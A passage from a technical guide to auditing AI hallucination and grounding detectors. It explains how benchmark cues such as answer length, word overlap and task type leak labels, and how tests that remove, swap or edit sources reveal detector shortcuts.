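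For a grounding benchmark, the base rate is the proportion of unsupported claims, which is often not one half. The formula also treats each occurrence as independent, which is not true of a stock phrase that a model repeats thousands of times. This makes no practical difference for "swimming", but it could push a borderline word past the threshold. Some datasets have relatively few cues. *CKBP v2* (2023), a test set for commonsense knowledge, reports 83 cues among the 3,852 words tested and describes them as harmless because the words were rare.

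Collecting more examples in the same way does not remove a cue. Gardner and colleagues show this with a model of a biased writer. Suppose a word is equally common in supported and unsupported claims, but the writer rejects a fraction r of the supported claims that contain it and writes others instead. For every unsupported claim with the word, only 1 − r supported ones remain, so the unsupported share is 1/(2 − r). If the writer rejects half, the share is 1/1.5, or 67%. A larger dataset brings the observed share closer to 67%, not 50%, and makes more such words statistically detectable.

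The starting assumption is deliberately strict. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, and that a program for sorting reviews can reasonably use the word. They object to counting that use as evidence that the program understands reviews. Similarly, a cue may help a grounding detector find errors in practice without showing that the detector can compare a claim with its source.

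### Hiding the source in grounding benchmarks

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a detector on HaluEval with the sources, then removed them at test time. F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering, from 0.82 to 0.79 on dialogue and from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries. The detector barely needed the passage for question answering, which suggests that it was not doing genuine entailment reasoning there, although Chundru and Biswas conclude from the overall drop that it does. They suggest that many false answers look implausible next to the question. Another likely reason is that ChatGPT often wrote a full sentence as the false answer when the true answer was a word or two.

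The result for summaries is harder to interpret. On a balanced set, a rule that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, so 0.73 is only slightly better. However, this detector was trained with the source, and one trained without it might find cues in the summaries that this one did not learn. Chundru and Biswas also split the data at random instead of by source, and they left the question in, so memorised material may have contributed to the 0.96. Leaks vary widely between benchmarks. The text-similarity control in *PARALLAX*, which separated HaluEval's answers almost perfectly, reached only 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

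Some leaks are visible without any training. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) examined PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about US company filings. The same model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated answers, but word counts for 15,443 pairs of answers show that the two classes differ greatly in length.

| Answers | Shortest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
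|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 28 | 55 | 67 | 88 | 76.5 |
| Faithful | 1 | 2 | 25 | 55 | 35.0 |

Suppose a detector only flags answers longer than 55 words. About three-quarters of the hallucinated answers are longer than that, so its recall is about 0.75. About a quarter of the faithful answers are too, so its false-alarm rate is about 0.25. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (0.75 + 0.75) / 2, or 75%, without reading the filing or the answer. A cutoff of 28 words does at least as well, because it catches every hallucinated answer (none is shorter) and clears at least half of the faithful ones.

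A proper test would set the threshold on some filings and score it on others. PHANTOM also pads each passage with text from the same filing, up to 30,000 tokens, so the same pair of answers can appear several times with different amounts of padding. A random split could put copies of a pair in both sets. That overlap matters much more for a neural classifier, which can memorise answers, than for a rule with one adjustable number.

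Other cues in PHANTOM are weaker or harder to use. Digits appear in 71.1% of the hallucinated answers and 66.9% of the faithful ones, so flagging every answer with a digit would give a balanced accuracy of only 52%. Measuring word overlap requires the source but no understanding of it. Chen, Zhu and Wang measured the share of each answer's three-word sequences that also occur in the source. The median was 0.338 for hallucinated answers and 0.545 for faithful ones.

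Low overlap doesn't reliably indicate an error, however. The faithful answers are either near-quotations with very high overlap or loose paraphrases with very low overlap. Most of the hallucinated answers lie in between. A detector that flags low overlap would therefore flag many faithful paraphrases. If it flagged every answer below 0.453, the upper quartile for hallucinated answers, its balanced accuracy would be between 62.5% and 75%.

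Changing only the instructions for generating false answers can have a large effect on how much a word count or an overlap score reveals about the label. Chen, Zhu and Wang generated new false answers of several kinds and checked each one separately. Answers with a wrong name or number averaged about 50 words, while those written in PHANTOM's original style averaged nearly 90. The overlap gap also shrank, probably because a small edit keeps most of the correct answer's wording. Average overlap was 0.271 for the confirmed hallucinations and 0.321 for the attempts that turned out to be faithful.

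### Length in ordinary answers

Length also predicts errors in ordinary answers to some extent, so it is not purely a by-product of these recipes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined answers by two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to three sets of general questions. The study did not ask the models for false answers. It also gave them no source, so the labels concern correctness rather than grounding. It labelled each answer in two ways, with GPT-4o-mini as a judge and with ROUGE-L, which measures the words that an answer shares, in order, with a short reference answer. Answers that scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L counted as hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC of answer length alone, averaged over the three question sets.

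| Model and prompt | Labels from the judge | Labels from ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples in the prompt | 0.643 | 0.790 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.644 | 0.908 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.671 | 0.692 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.693 | 0.865 |

The answers in each row are the same, so the difference between the columns comes entirely from the labels. ROUGE-L penalises long answers even when they are right. For instance, the reference answer to a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written is "1813". A model replied with a correct 12-word sentence that also names Jane Austen. Only one of its words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and the score is 2/13, or 0.15. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words scores below 0.3 and counts as a hallucination. Length then predicts the label because the labelling rule partly measures length.

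*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same problem more generally. A method that measures faithfulness to a short reference may penalise an answer for adding correct information. Unlike the full source in a grounding test, a one-word reference answer isn't meant to contain everything a good answer might include.

The judge's labels are more trustworthy than ROUGE-L's, matching human opinion much more closely on 200 answers chosen to include many on which the two disagreed. With the judge's labels, length still has an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69. Refusals could account for part of this, because the study counts them as hallucinations and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris". With five examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in one set, and these refusals made up over a quarter of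 its answers labeled as hallucinations there. But Mistral refused only 117 of the same questions, and length still had an AUROC of 0.664 on its answers.

The rest may be a real link between length and error. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Even without this, longer answers would be more likely to contain an error because they have more sentences that could be wrong. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, a ten-sentence answer has about a 40% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. Any benchmark that gives one label to a whole answer will therefore tend to show more errors in longer answers.

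An auditor can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Labelling each sentence separately should weaken the link between length and label if long answers fail only because they contain more statements. Relabelling a sample by hand will show whether the labelling rule penalises length. The most direct check is to have the same model answer the same questions normally, label the answers and compare their length gap with the benchmark's. PHANTOM's gap seems to come mostly from how the benchmark was built, because at least half of its faithful answers are shorter than its shortest hallucinated one. Natural errors have no such minimum length, since even a one-word answer can be wrong.

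Even when longer answers really are more likely to be unsupported, length is a poor substitute for checking the source. A developer can use it to decide that 90-word answers deserve more scrutiny than 10-word ones, but not to tell which of two 90-word answers is unsupported. The auditor can therefore group the examples by length and score the detector within each group, where word count helps little.

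### Natural errors and uneven error rates

Benchmarks of natural errors can also leak the label through the type of example, if some types contain many more errors than others. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in RAGTruth, which covers three tasks. When Llama-2-7B turned structured data into prose, 86% of its responses contained an error, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal activations, scored 0.73 on the same data.

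People labelled these errors but did not insert them, so an audit of the editing process would find nothing wrong. The leak comes from pooling the three tasks. Niu and colleagues, who built RAGTruth, reported results for each task separately, and within a single task the rule can't tell responses apart because it gives them all the same label. If the auditor compares the partial-input baseline with the majority rate for the whole benchmark, a classifier that only recognises the task will appear to have found cues in the wording. The fair comparison is with the majority rate within each task, and within each model's output where the benchmark includes several models.

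## Testing whether the detector uses the cues

A partial-input baseline can show that a dataset contains cues, but not whether a detector uses them. According to *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a word-based classifier given only the answers in HaluBench reaches an AUROC of 0.84. Lynx could therefore do well on much of HaluBench without using the sources, but it may use them anyway. To find out, an auditor has to change the detector's input or select particular examples, and see how this affects the verdicts.

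### What a baseline leaves open

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a person learning the task. A person who never sees the premises can learn only the cues, while one who sees the full examples might rely on the cues or might learn to do the task properly. A strong partial-input baseline therefore shows only that a detector might ignore the source.

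A dataset can also contain cues that a partial-input baseline misses. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with a modified version of SNLI that has one code word added to each premise and another to each hypothesis. If the premise has code word A, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. If the premise has C or E instead, the same three words indicate different labels. Neither code word reveals the label alone, so a classifier needs both texts to use the code, but with both it can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

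Real datasets contain milder versions of this. In ordinary SNLI, a BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise. With that noun, the classifier correctly labeled 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. For example, it labeled the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once the word "camera" was added, apparently because children who face a camera in SNLI's captions are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. But the noun does carry a little real information about the scene, so some of the gain may be legitimate.

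In grounding benchmarks, an obvious cue of this kind is a number that doesn't appear in the source, such as "1978" in the earlier example about the Lindau ferry museum. A claim-only baseline can't detect this cue, so an auditor should also train a baseline on simple comparisons, such as the share of the claim's words and numbers that appear in the source.

### Splitting the test set

The easiest test of a detector requires no new examples. The auditor splits the test set into an easy part, which the claim-only classifier gets right, and a hard part, which it gets wrong, then scores the detector on each. The detector passes if the two scores are similar. A much lower score on the hard part suggests that the detector relies on the same cues as the classifier.

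Gururangan and colleagues did this with three natural language inference models. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap was wider on MultiNLI, where it scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

The gap between DIIN's accuracy on the easy and hard parts doesn't by itself establish that it uses the cues. The easy part contains the examples that the claim-only classifier gets right, and the hard part contains those it gets wrong, so a model that copied the classifier would score 100% on the easy part and 0% on the hard part. DIIN scored 72.7% on the hard part, which means it often used the premise to overrule the cues.

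Wrong labels can also produce a gap. Suppose 50 labels in a test set of 1,000 are wrong, and the claim-only classifier matches 670 labels, including 10 of the wrong ones. The hard part then has 330 examples, 40 of them with wrong labels. A perfect detector would score 290/330, or 88%, on the hard part and 660/670, or 99%, on the easy part, without using any cue. The hard part may also require more difficult reasoning. Many easy SNLI examples require only a simple inference, such as that a dog is an animal. Before drawing conclusions from a gap, an auditor should relabel a sample from both parts by hand.

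The hard part is useful for comparing detectors, but it has cues of its own. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if "no" usually marks a contradiction, the examples with "no" that remain in the hard part are mostly neutral or entailed.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, apply the same idea to prompted judges. Their judges read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step where it went wrong. Like grounding, this task should require a comparison, in this case between one step and the rest of the log. On a benchmark called AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only one step at a time each found 82 of 163 errors, but they had only 36 in common. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, or 57%. This is slightly better than its 50% overall, so GPT-4.1 is probably not using the classifier's cues.

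The split fails when the leak gives away nearly every error. On ALFAgent, another of their benchmarks, the one-step classifier found all 311 errors, so there was no hard part to test.

### Removing or exchanging the source

An auditor can also delete the source and rerun the detector. An empty source supports nothing, so a good detector should stop accepting claims. When Chundru and Biswas tried this with the HaluEval detector they trained, its results on question answering barely changed.

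Unchanged verdicts are a bad sign, but the test has confounds. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, object that a model trained on complete inputs may behave oddly on incomplete ones, regardless of how it behaves in normal use. Deleting one of several passages causes a smaller version of this problem. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) notes that the deletion shortens the context and moves the later text, and that either change can affect the model's output.

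An experiment on fact-checkers shows how hard it can be to interpret the result of removing evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge FEVER claims and cite the sentences they used, then removed those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. The right answer should change to "not enough information". A Llama model fine-tuned on FEVER started with 96.2% accuracy and still gave the original correct label for about 86% of the claims after the first removal. Without fine-tuning, the same model gave the original correct label for 83% of the claims before the removal and about 47% after it.

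Deng and colleagues blame facts that the model memorised in earlier training. Cues in the claims could have the same effect, and FEVER has plenty of them. Another, simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning data had no examples labelled "not enough information", so fine-tuning did little to teach the model to give that answer. When the team added examples with the evidence removed and that label attached, the model almost always changed its verdict. The experiment shows that the fine-tuned model didn't need the evidence, but it doesn't show what the model used instead.

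Replacing the source with another one, instead of removing text, keeps the input complete. Elazar and colleagues start with the examples for which a model predicted entailment or contradiction. They keep each hypothesis and replace its premise with one from a random example in the same dataset. The two texts are then almost always unrelated, so the correct label is neutral. They repeat the replacement five times for each example and count how often the prediction changes.

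The results depended more on the dataset than on the model. Models fine-tuned on RTE, a small entailment dataset, changed their predictions at least 97% of the time. Those fine-tuned on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often still called a hypothesis entailed or contradicted by an unrelated premise. But a strong partial-input baseline did not always mean a low score. Questions alone were highly predictive in three reading-comprehension datasets, and models trained on those datasets still changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

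Prompted models can also fail. On MultiNLI, GPT-3 changed its prediction 93% of the time with no examples in the prompt, 66% with one example of each label and 62% with three. Its ordinary accuracy rose as examples were added. It may have picked up cues from the examples, although Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may instead have memorised parts of the benchmark. In either case, an auditor should test a prompted detector with the exact prompt its developer intends to use.

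The museum example shows what an exchange can detect. The question is "Since when has Keller run the museum?", and the original article gives 1987. The edited article differs only in giving 1992, and the unrelated article mentions neither year. One faulty detector accepts answers of up to three words and flags longer ones. Another accepts an answer if its numbers appear in the source.

| Source | Answer | Correct verdict | Length rule | Number rule |
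|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 1987 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Original article | She has run it since 1992. | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Unrelated article | 1987 | Unsupported | Supported (wrong) | Unsupported |
| Unrelated article | She has run it since 1992. | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Edited article | 1987 | Unsupported | Supported (wrong) | Unsupported |
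| Edited article | She has run it since 1992. | Supported | Unsupported (wrong) | Supported |

Both rules judge every answer correctly with the original article. With the unrelated article, the length rule wrongly accepts "1987". The longer answer doesn't help test the rule, because neither article supports it. A random exchange can therefore expose shortcuts that make a detector accept claims, but not those that make it flag them. An auditor should report how many of the originally accepted claims the detector rejects after the exchange. If the count included claims it had already flagged, a detector that flags everything would look perfect.

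The auditor also has to check that the new source doesn't support the claim. Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI from their study because the neutral label was right for only 35 of the 50 exchanged pairs they inspected. Many SNLI captions describe a man or a woman doing something ordinary, so two random texts often seem to be about the same person. A benchmark with many passages from the same company filings could have a similar problem.

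The number rule passes every row, since an unrelated article rarely contains the right numbers. Shuffling the words of the original source would make this kind of matching easier to spot, because it keeps the vocabulary but destroys most of the meaning. A detector that still accepts the claim is probably matching words. As with removal, though, scrambled text is unlike anything the detector receives in normal use.

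### Editing the source to reverse the label

A small edit to the source can make an unsupported claim supported. The claim stays the same, so a detector that ignores the source must give the same verdict before and after the edit. In the table, changing the year in the article reverses both correct verdicts, and the length rule then gets both wrong. Such edits expose cues for flagging claims as well as cues for accepting them.

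Srikanth and Rudinger tested a RoBERTa model this way. They took SNLI examples whose labels a simple model could predict, either from the hypothesis alone or from the words in the premise and hypothesis. They then rewrote 300 premises by hand. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara, which entails the same hypothesis.

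| Original label | New label | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited examples, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. A bag-of-words model given both the premise and the hypothesis scored only 16% on the edited examples. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, even though SNLI's hypotheses contain cues to the label.

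Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it is only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. This exception is important for grounding because neutral hypotheses correspond to claims that add something to the source, the more common kind of natural error in RAGTruth. It suggests that a model may keep rejecting a claim that looks like an addition after the source has been changed to support it. The result is tentative but worth following up, since there are only 50 examples and some may be hard for other reasons.

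For prompted judges, the closest experiment is about answer grading. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to mark the candidate correct if it agreed with the reference. They then replaced the reference with a false answer and wrote a new candidate to match. Pairing both references with both candidates gives four cases, as in the first and last pairs of rows in the museum table. Each candidate is correct under one reference and incorrect under the other, so a judge that ignores the reference scores 50%.

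On science questions with a random false reference, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer judges do not necessarily have this weakness. The judges' main mistake was rejecting candidates that matched the false reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the new reference was an answer the judge believed, which suggests that the judge's own knowledge caused the drop, rather than surface cues. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced the drop from 49 to 34 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased it to 66.

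An auditor who edits sources should include some facts that the detector can't know, such as the history of an invented museum. If the detector's verdicts change after edits to invented facts but not after edits to famous ones, it is probably relying on memory. If they change after neither, it is more likely relying on surface cues.

### Cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer

If the auditor suspects that the detector follows a particular rule, the most informative examples are those where the rule and the correct verdict disagree. An article might say that Keller joined the museum as a volunteer in 1987 and took charge in 1992. The number rule would wrongly accept "1987" as the year she took charge. For a benchmark like PHANTOM, where Chen, Zhu and Wang found that false answers are much longer than faithful ones, the auditor would collect short false answers and long faithful ones.

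McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a dataset called HANS on this principle in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. Its main target is the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. The rule works for many ordinary examples, but it fails for the premise "The captain thanked the curator" and the hypothesis "The curator thanked the captain". HANS contains examples where the rule holds and examples where it fails. A model that understands the sentences should do well on both kinds, while one that relies on word overlap gets nearly all of the second kind wrong. BERT and other models trained on MultiNLI did very poorly on the second kind. Elazar and colleagues note that a model that relies on word overlap could still do almost perfectly on their exchange test, because random pairs of texts share few words.

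HANS only tests rules that someone has thought of. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) proposed contrast sets, which don't require anyone to guess the rule in advance. People who know a dataset well make small changes to its test examples, usually to reverse the label. The auditor then counts how often the model gets both the original and the edited versions right. If an edit reverses the label by changing only the source, a detector that ignores the source gets exactly one of the two versions right, so it has 50% accuracy but never gets a complete pair right.

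Xu and Gao provide unusually direct evidence that fine-tuned models learn traces of the process that made the errors. To create ALFAgent's errors, the benchmark's makers inserted an instruction into an agent's prompt at one step and let the run continue. The later steps have no recorded reasoning, so in 310 of the 311 runs, the last step with any reasoning is the wrong one. Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these labels scored 99.7% to 100%, compared with 59% for a prompted GPT-4.1.

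Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning about the task. The error stayed where it was, but the reasoning no longer stopped there. The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. The added text might have made the task harder for every model, so they also tested one of the models on it before fine-tuning. That model lost only 4.5 points, so the much larger losses after fine-tuning must come mostly from what the judges learned during it.

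The fine-tuned judges moved their answer to the new last step with reasoning at most 8% of the time. An auditor who measured only this might have concluded that the judges didn't depend on the cue. A detector can depend on a cue without following it in any simple way, so the auditor should also measure the loss in accuracy.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, apply similar checks to detectors that read a model's written reasoning. These detectors compare ten attempts at the same question and treat disagreement as a sign of error. The detectors have no source document, and the errors occur naturally. One check, FORCE, replaces the final answer in every attempt with the correct one, and the other, REMOVE, deletes the steps that announce the answer. Both keep the rest of the reasoning and the original label, so a detector that relies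 on the reasoning should still separate right attempts from wrong ones.

Several detectors did poorly. RACE, which combines the consistency of the reasoning with agreement on the answer, had an AUROC of 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE on one set of science questions. The 0.24 means it usually ranked correct attempts as more suspect than incorrect ones. A detector based on the meaning of the answers scored exactly 0.50 under FORCE for every model and dataset.

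That last result is weaker evidence against the detector than it looks. If all ten answers are identical, a detector that only measures disagreement between answers gives every question the same score, so the result has to be 0.50. FORCE confirms how such a detector works but doesn't reveal a hidden flaw. TRACT, the detector that Zollicoffer and colleagues propose, is more stable, but it is designed to ignore the steps that announce an answer. It also relies on surface features, such as step length and the number of question marks. Its stability shows that it doesn't depend on the final answer, but doesn't show that it checks the logic, and the team doesn't claim that it does.

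The same approach works for a grounding detector. The auditor can rewrite all the claims in one style, or to about the same length, while keeping the facts and labels. A detector that compares facts with the source should score about the same afterwards.

### Changing who writes the errors

An auditor who doesn't know which cues to suspect can test a detector on errors from a different writer. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found that models often did worse on examples from human annotators whose work was not in the training data. With synthetic negatives, the auditor trains the detector on one language model's errors and tests it on another's. A large drop in performance suggests that the detector learned patterns specific to the first model's writing.

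A small drop, like the one in *HalluPeer*, is harder to interpret because language models share many habits. Proebsting and Poliak's hypothesis-only classifiers did far better than guessing on other models' text, so a detector that relied entirely on such cues could still do well on the test. The auditor should therefore also test a claim-only classifier with the same change of writer. If its score falls to chance while the detector's stays high, the detector must be using something else. If both scores stay high, the test gives little evidence about whether the detector relies on the cues.

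A large drop is ambiguous too, since the second model may write subtler errors. Testing a detector trained on neither set, such as a prompted judge, can help. If the judge scores equally well on both sets but the trained detector does much worse on the new one, lost cues are the more likely reason for the drop.

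## Comparing scores on manufactured and natural errors

A detector that passes every test for shortcuts may still miss the errors that models make in ordinary work, because those errors may be of a different kind from manufactured ones. The most direct check is to score the same detector on both. Few teams have done this, and in most of their comparisons something else also differs, such as the subject matter or the share of claims that are unsupported.

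### Edited and real news summaries

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) makes an early comparison using two collections of news articles. In CNN/DailyMail, the reference summaries have several sentences and stay close to the article's wording. In XSum, which consists of BBC articles, the reference summary is the article's first sentence, which often contains details missing from the rest of the article.

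They trained detectors on two kinds of manufactured error. One kind came from FactCC's swaps and negations. For the other, a paraphrasing model produced ranked rewordings of a reference summary, and the researchers took the tenth-best, which was more likely to contain a mistake. They then tested each detector on new examples made the same way and on real, human-labelled summaries, 503 from CNN/DailyMail and 500 from XSum. The table gives the range over three detector designs. The scores on real summaries are balanced accuracies, so chance is 50%.

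| Training errors | Collection | New manufactured errors | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC edits | CNN/DailyMail | 95–96% | 72–77% |
| Paraphrasing mistakes | CNN/DailyMail | 91–98% | 64–72% |
| FactCC edits | XSum | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| Paraphrasing mistakes | XSum | 96–98% | 52–54% |

The XSum detectors were almost perfect on manufactured errors but almost useless on real ones. The CNN/DailyMail scores on real summaries may be slightly too high, because Goyal and Durrett used other human-labelled summaries to decide which stage of training to test. This choice affected the scores because accuracy on real summaries fluctuated during training, while accuracy on manufactured errors rose steadily. A developer with only manufactured errors would therefore not have known when to stop training.

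Mislabeled training data may also have contributed to the collapse on XSum. Both recipes treat the reference summary as supported, but Goyal and Durrett cite an earlier estimate that 75% of XSum's references contain something the article does not support. The detectors therefore learned to accept many unsupported details. CNN/DailyMail's references are much more reliable, so the drop of about 20 points there is better evidence about the effect of unrealistic errors.

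To see how the errors differed, the two researchers read 100 XSum summaries by BART, a leading summarisation model at the time, and 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by ten systems. On a shared sample, they agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time, so the proportions here are approximate. About 60% of the XSum errors added new information. In the study's examples, an article describes Dilma Rousseff leaving Brazil's presidential palace, and one summary puts the palace in Rio de Janeiro while another puts it in "the capital, brussels". Errors were much rarer in CNN/DailyMail, and most garbled an event when a system shortened or merged sentences. One summary had two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's edits rarely produce this kind of mistake; nearly all their event errors come from swapped pronouns.

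Goyal and Durrett trained the same designs on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries. The best one, which checks each grammatical link between two words, scored 78.7% on real summaries, compared with 51–53% when trained on manufactured errors. Changing the training data therefore closed about 26 points of a roughly 43-point gap. The rest could reflect harder errors, inconsistent human labels or the small number of examples. Much of the gain depended on people marking the exact words that were wrong. A detector trained only on whether each summary was supported reached 65.6%.

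In one comparison, however, training on natural errors from a different dataset worked less well than training on manufactured errors from the test dataset. The best detector trained on XSum's human labels scored 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, while the same team reached 76.7% with manufactured errors from CNN/DailyMail itself.

The choice of summarisation system affected scores much less than the choice of collection. For each of four XSum systems, the researchers compared a detector whose training data included some of that system's summaries with one trained only on other systems' summaries. The scores differed by less than three points, and three of the four were higher without the system's own summaries. All four systems were trained on the same XSum references, which may explain why their errors were alike. If a manufactured test set and a natural one come from different collections, a gap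 in scores between them may have little to do with what produced the errors.

### The same detectors on HaluEval and RAGTruth

*From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new detector, but its results also allow a similar comparison. It tests 14 detector set-ups on HaluBench, the mixed benchmark released with Lynx. About half of the answers in HaluBench's HaluEval part are false ones that ChatGPT wrote, while the RAGTruth part has 740 supported answers and 160 natural errors.

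Thirteen of the 14 set-ups had a balanced accuracy between 3 and 28 points lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval. The table shows seven of them, along with their scores on DROP, where GPT-4o made the errors by editing correct answers. The counts in the last two columns were calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Detector | HaluEval | DROP | RAGTruth | Errors caught in RAGTruth (of 160) | False alarms in RAGTruth (of 740) |
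|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | 87.0% | 64.8% | 58.9% | 39 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 83.0% | 67.0% | 61.5% | 52 | 70 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.8% | 65.3% | 67.3% | 135 | 368 |
| HHEM | 66.6% | 50.8% | 72.4% | 83 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted, with reasoning | 77.7% | 80.1% | 74.2% | 108 | 142 |
| HDM-4B-RL, with reasoning | 84.0% | 75.1% | 74.9% | 115 | 164 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 83.3% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 123 | 147 |

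Lynx-8B, the smaller version of Lynx, had the largest drop. It caught only 39 of the 160 natural errors, but its ordinary accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 81.1% because most of the RAGTruth answers are supported. Lynx-8B raised too few alarms on RAGTruth, although training on a set where half the answers were false might have led it to raise too many.

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the largest detector in the MiniCheck family, had the opposite problem: it caught 135 of the errors but also flagged half of the supported answers. Liu and colleagues ran the specialised classifiers with their default settings, and a threshold that suits one benchmark may not suit another. Adjusting the threshold on a few natural examples could therefore remove some of the drop. This would fit the near-identical AUROCs of Chen and colleagues' prompted judge on the two benchmarks, since AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

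Threshold problems probably don't explain the whole gap, because reasoning also made a large difference. Qwen3-32B scored 81.3% on HaluEval and 57.0% on RAGTruth when it answered immediately, and 77.7% and 74.2% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The gap shrank from 24 points to less than 4. This may be because detecting natural errors often requires careful comparison with the source, while many of HaluEval's false answers look wrong at a glance. The slightly lower HaluEval score may come from the benchmark's labels, because a careful reader may find that the passage supports some of the deliberately vague answers.

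Manufactured errors are sometimes harder to detect than natural ones. HHEM, a small open detector from Vectara, was close to chance on the edited DROP answers but reached 72.4% on RAGTruth. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B also did slightly worse on DROP. Many DROP questions require arithmetic or comparing several numbers, so a subtle edit can be harder to catch than a natural error in a simpler answer. A developer who compared RAGTruth only with DROP might conclude that manufactured errors make some detectors look worse than they are.

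Results from the study's own detector, HDM-4B-RL, suggest that training on manufactured errors can also improve detection of natural ones. Liu and colleagues built it by training the general model Qwen3-4B on about 18,000 examples drawn from Wikipedia, a third of them with manufactured errors. Balanced accuracy rose from 75.2% to 84.0% on HaluEval and from 60.6% to 74.9% on RAGTruth, so the larger gain was on natural errors. On RAGTruth, the trained model caught 115 errors instead of 52, but its false alarms rose from 83 to 164.

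### A different mix of errors

Scores can also differ because the two test sets contain different mixes of error types, even if the detector catches each type equally often in both. Suppose it catches 90% of swapped names and 50% of added details. If swaps make up 80% of the manufactured errors and additions 20%, its recall is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If the natural errors have the reverse mix, recall falls to 58%. This drop occurs even though the detector uses no shortcut and each type of error is equally subtle in both sets.

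*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good data on this mix. It studies language models that turn a word problem, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, into equations and then into code that solves them. An error is any place where the equations depart from the problem or the code departs from the equations. Experts first certified correct solutions to 484 problems, and the team then made 1,266 faulty versions of these solutions, each with one deliberate error. The team also had 13 language models solve the same problems, and experts labelled all 6,292 results. Drawing the manufactured and natural errors from the same problems removes one of the main weaknesses of the HaluEval and RAGTruth comparison.

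| Where the error is | Share of injected errors | Share of natural error labels |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (what to maximise or minimise) | 21% | 4% |
| Decision variables | 28% | 46% |
| Constraints | 20% | 23% |
| Code | 30% | 27% |

The injected errors are spread so evenly because the team aimed for 30 examples of each of 83 detailed error types, though they could not produce a clean example for 25 of the types. In the natural set, one small model, Qwen3-4B, accounts for 397 of the 675 solutions with code errors. The team also left out some of the strongest models because these models would have made too few errors on the problems. The mix of errors in a natural test set depends on which models produced it.

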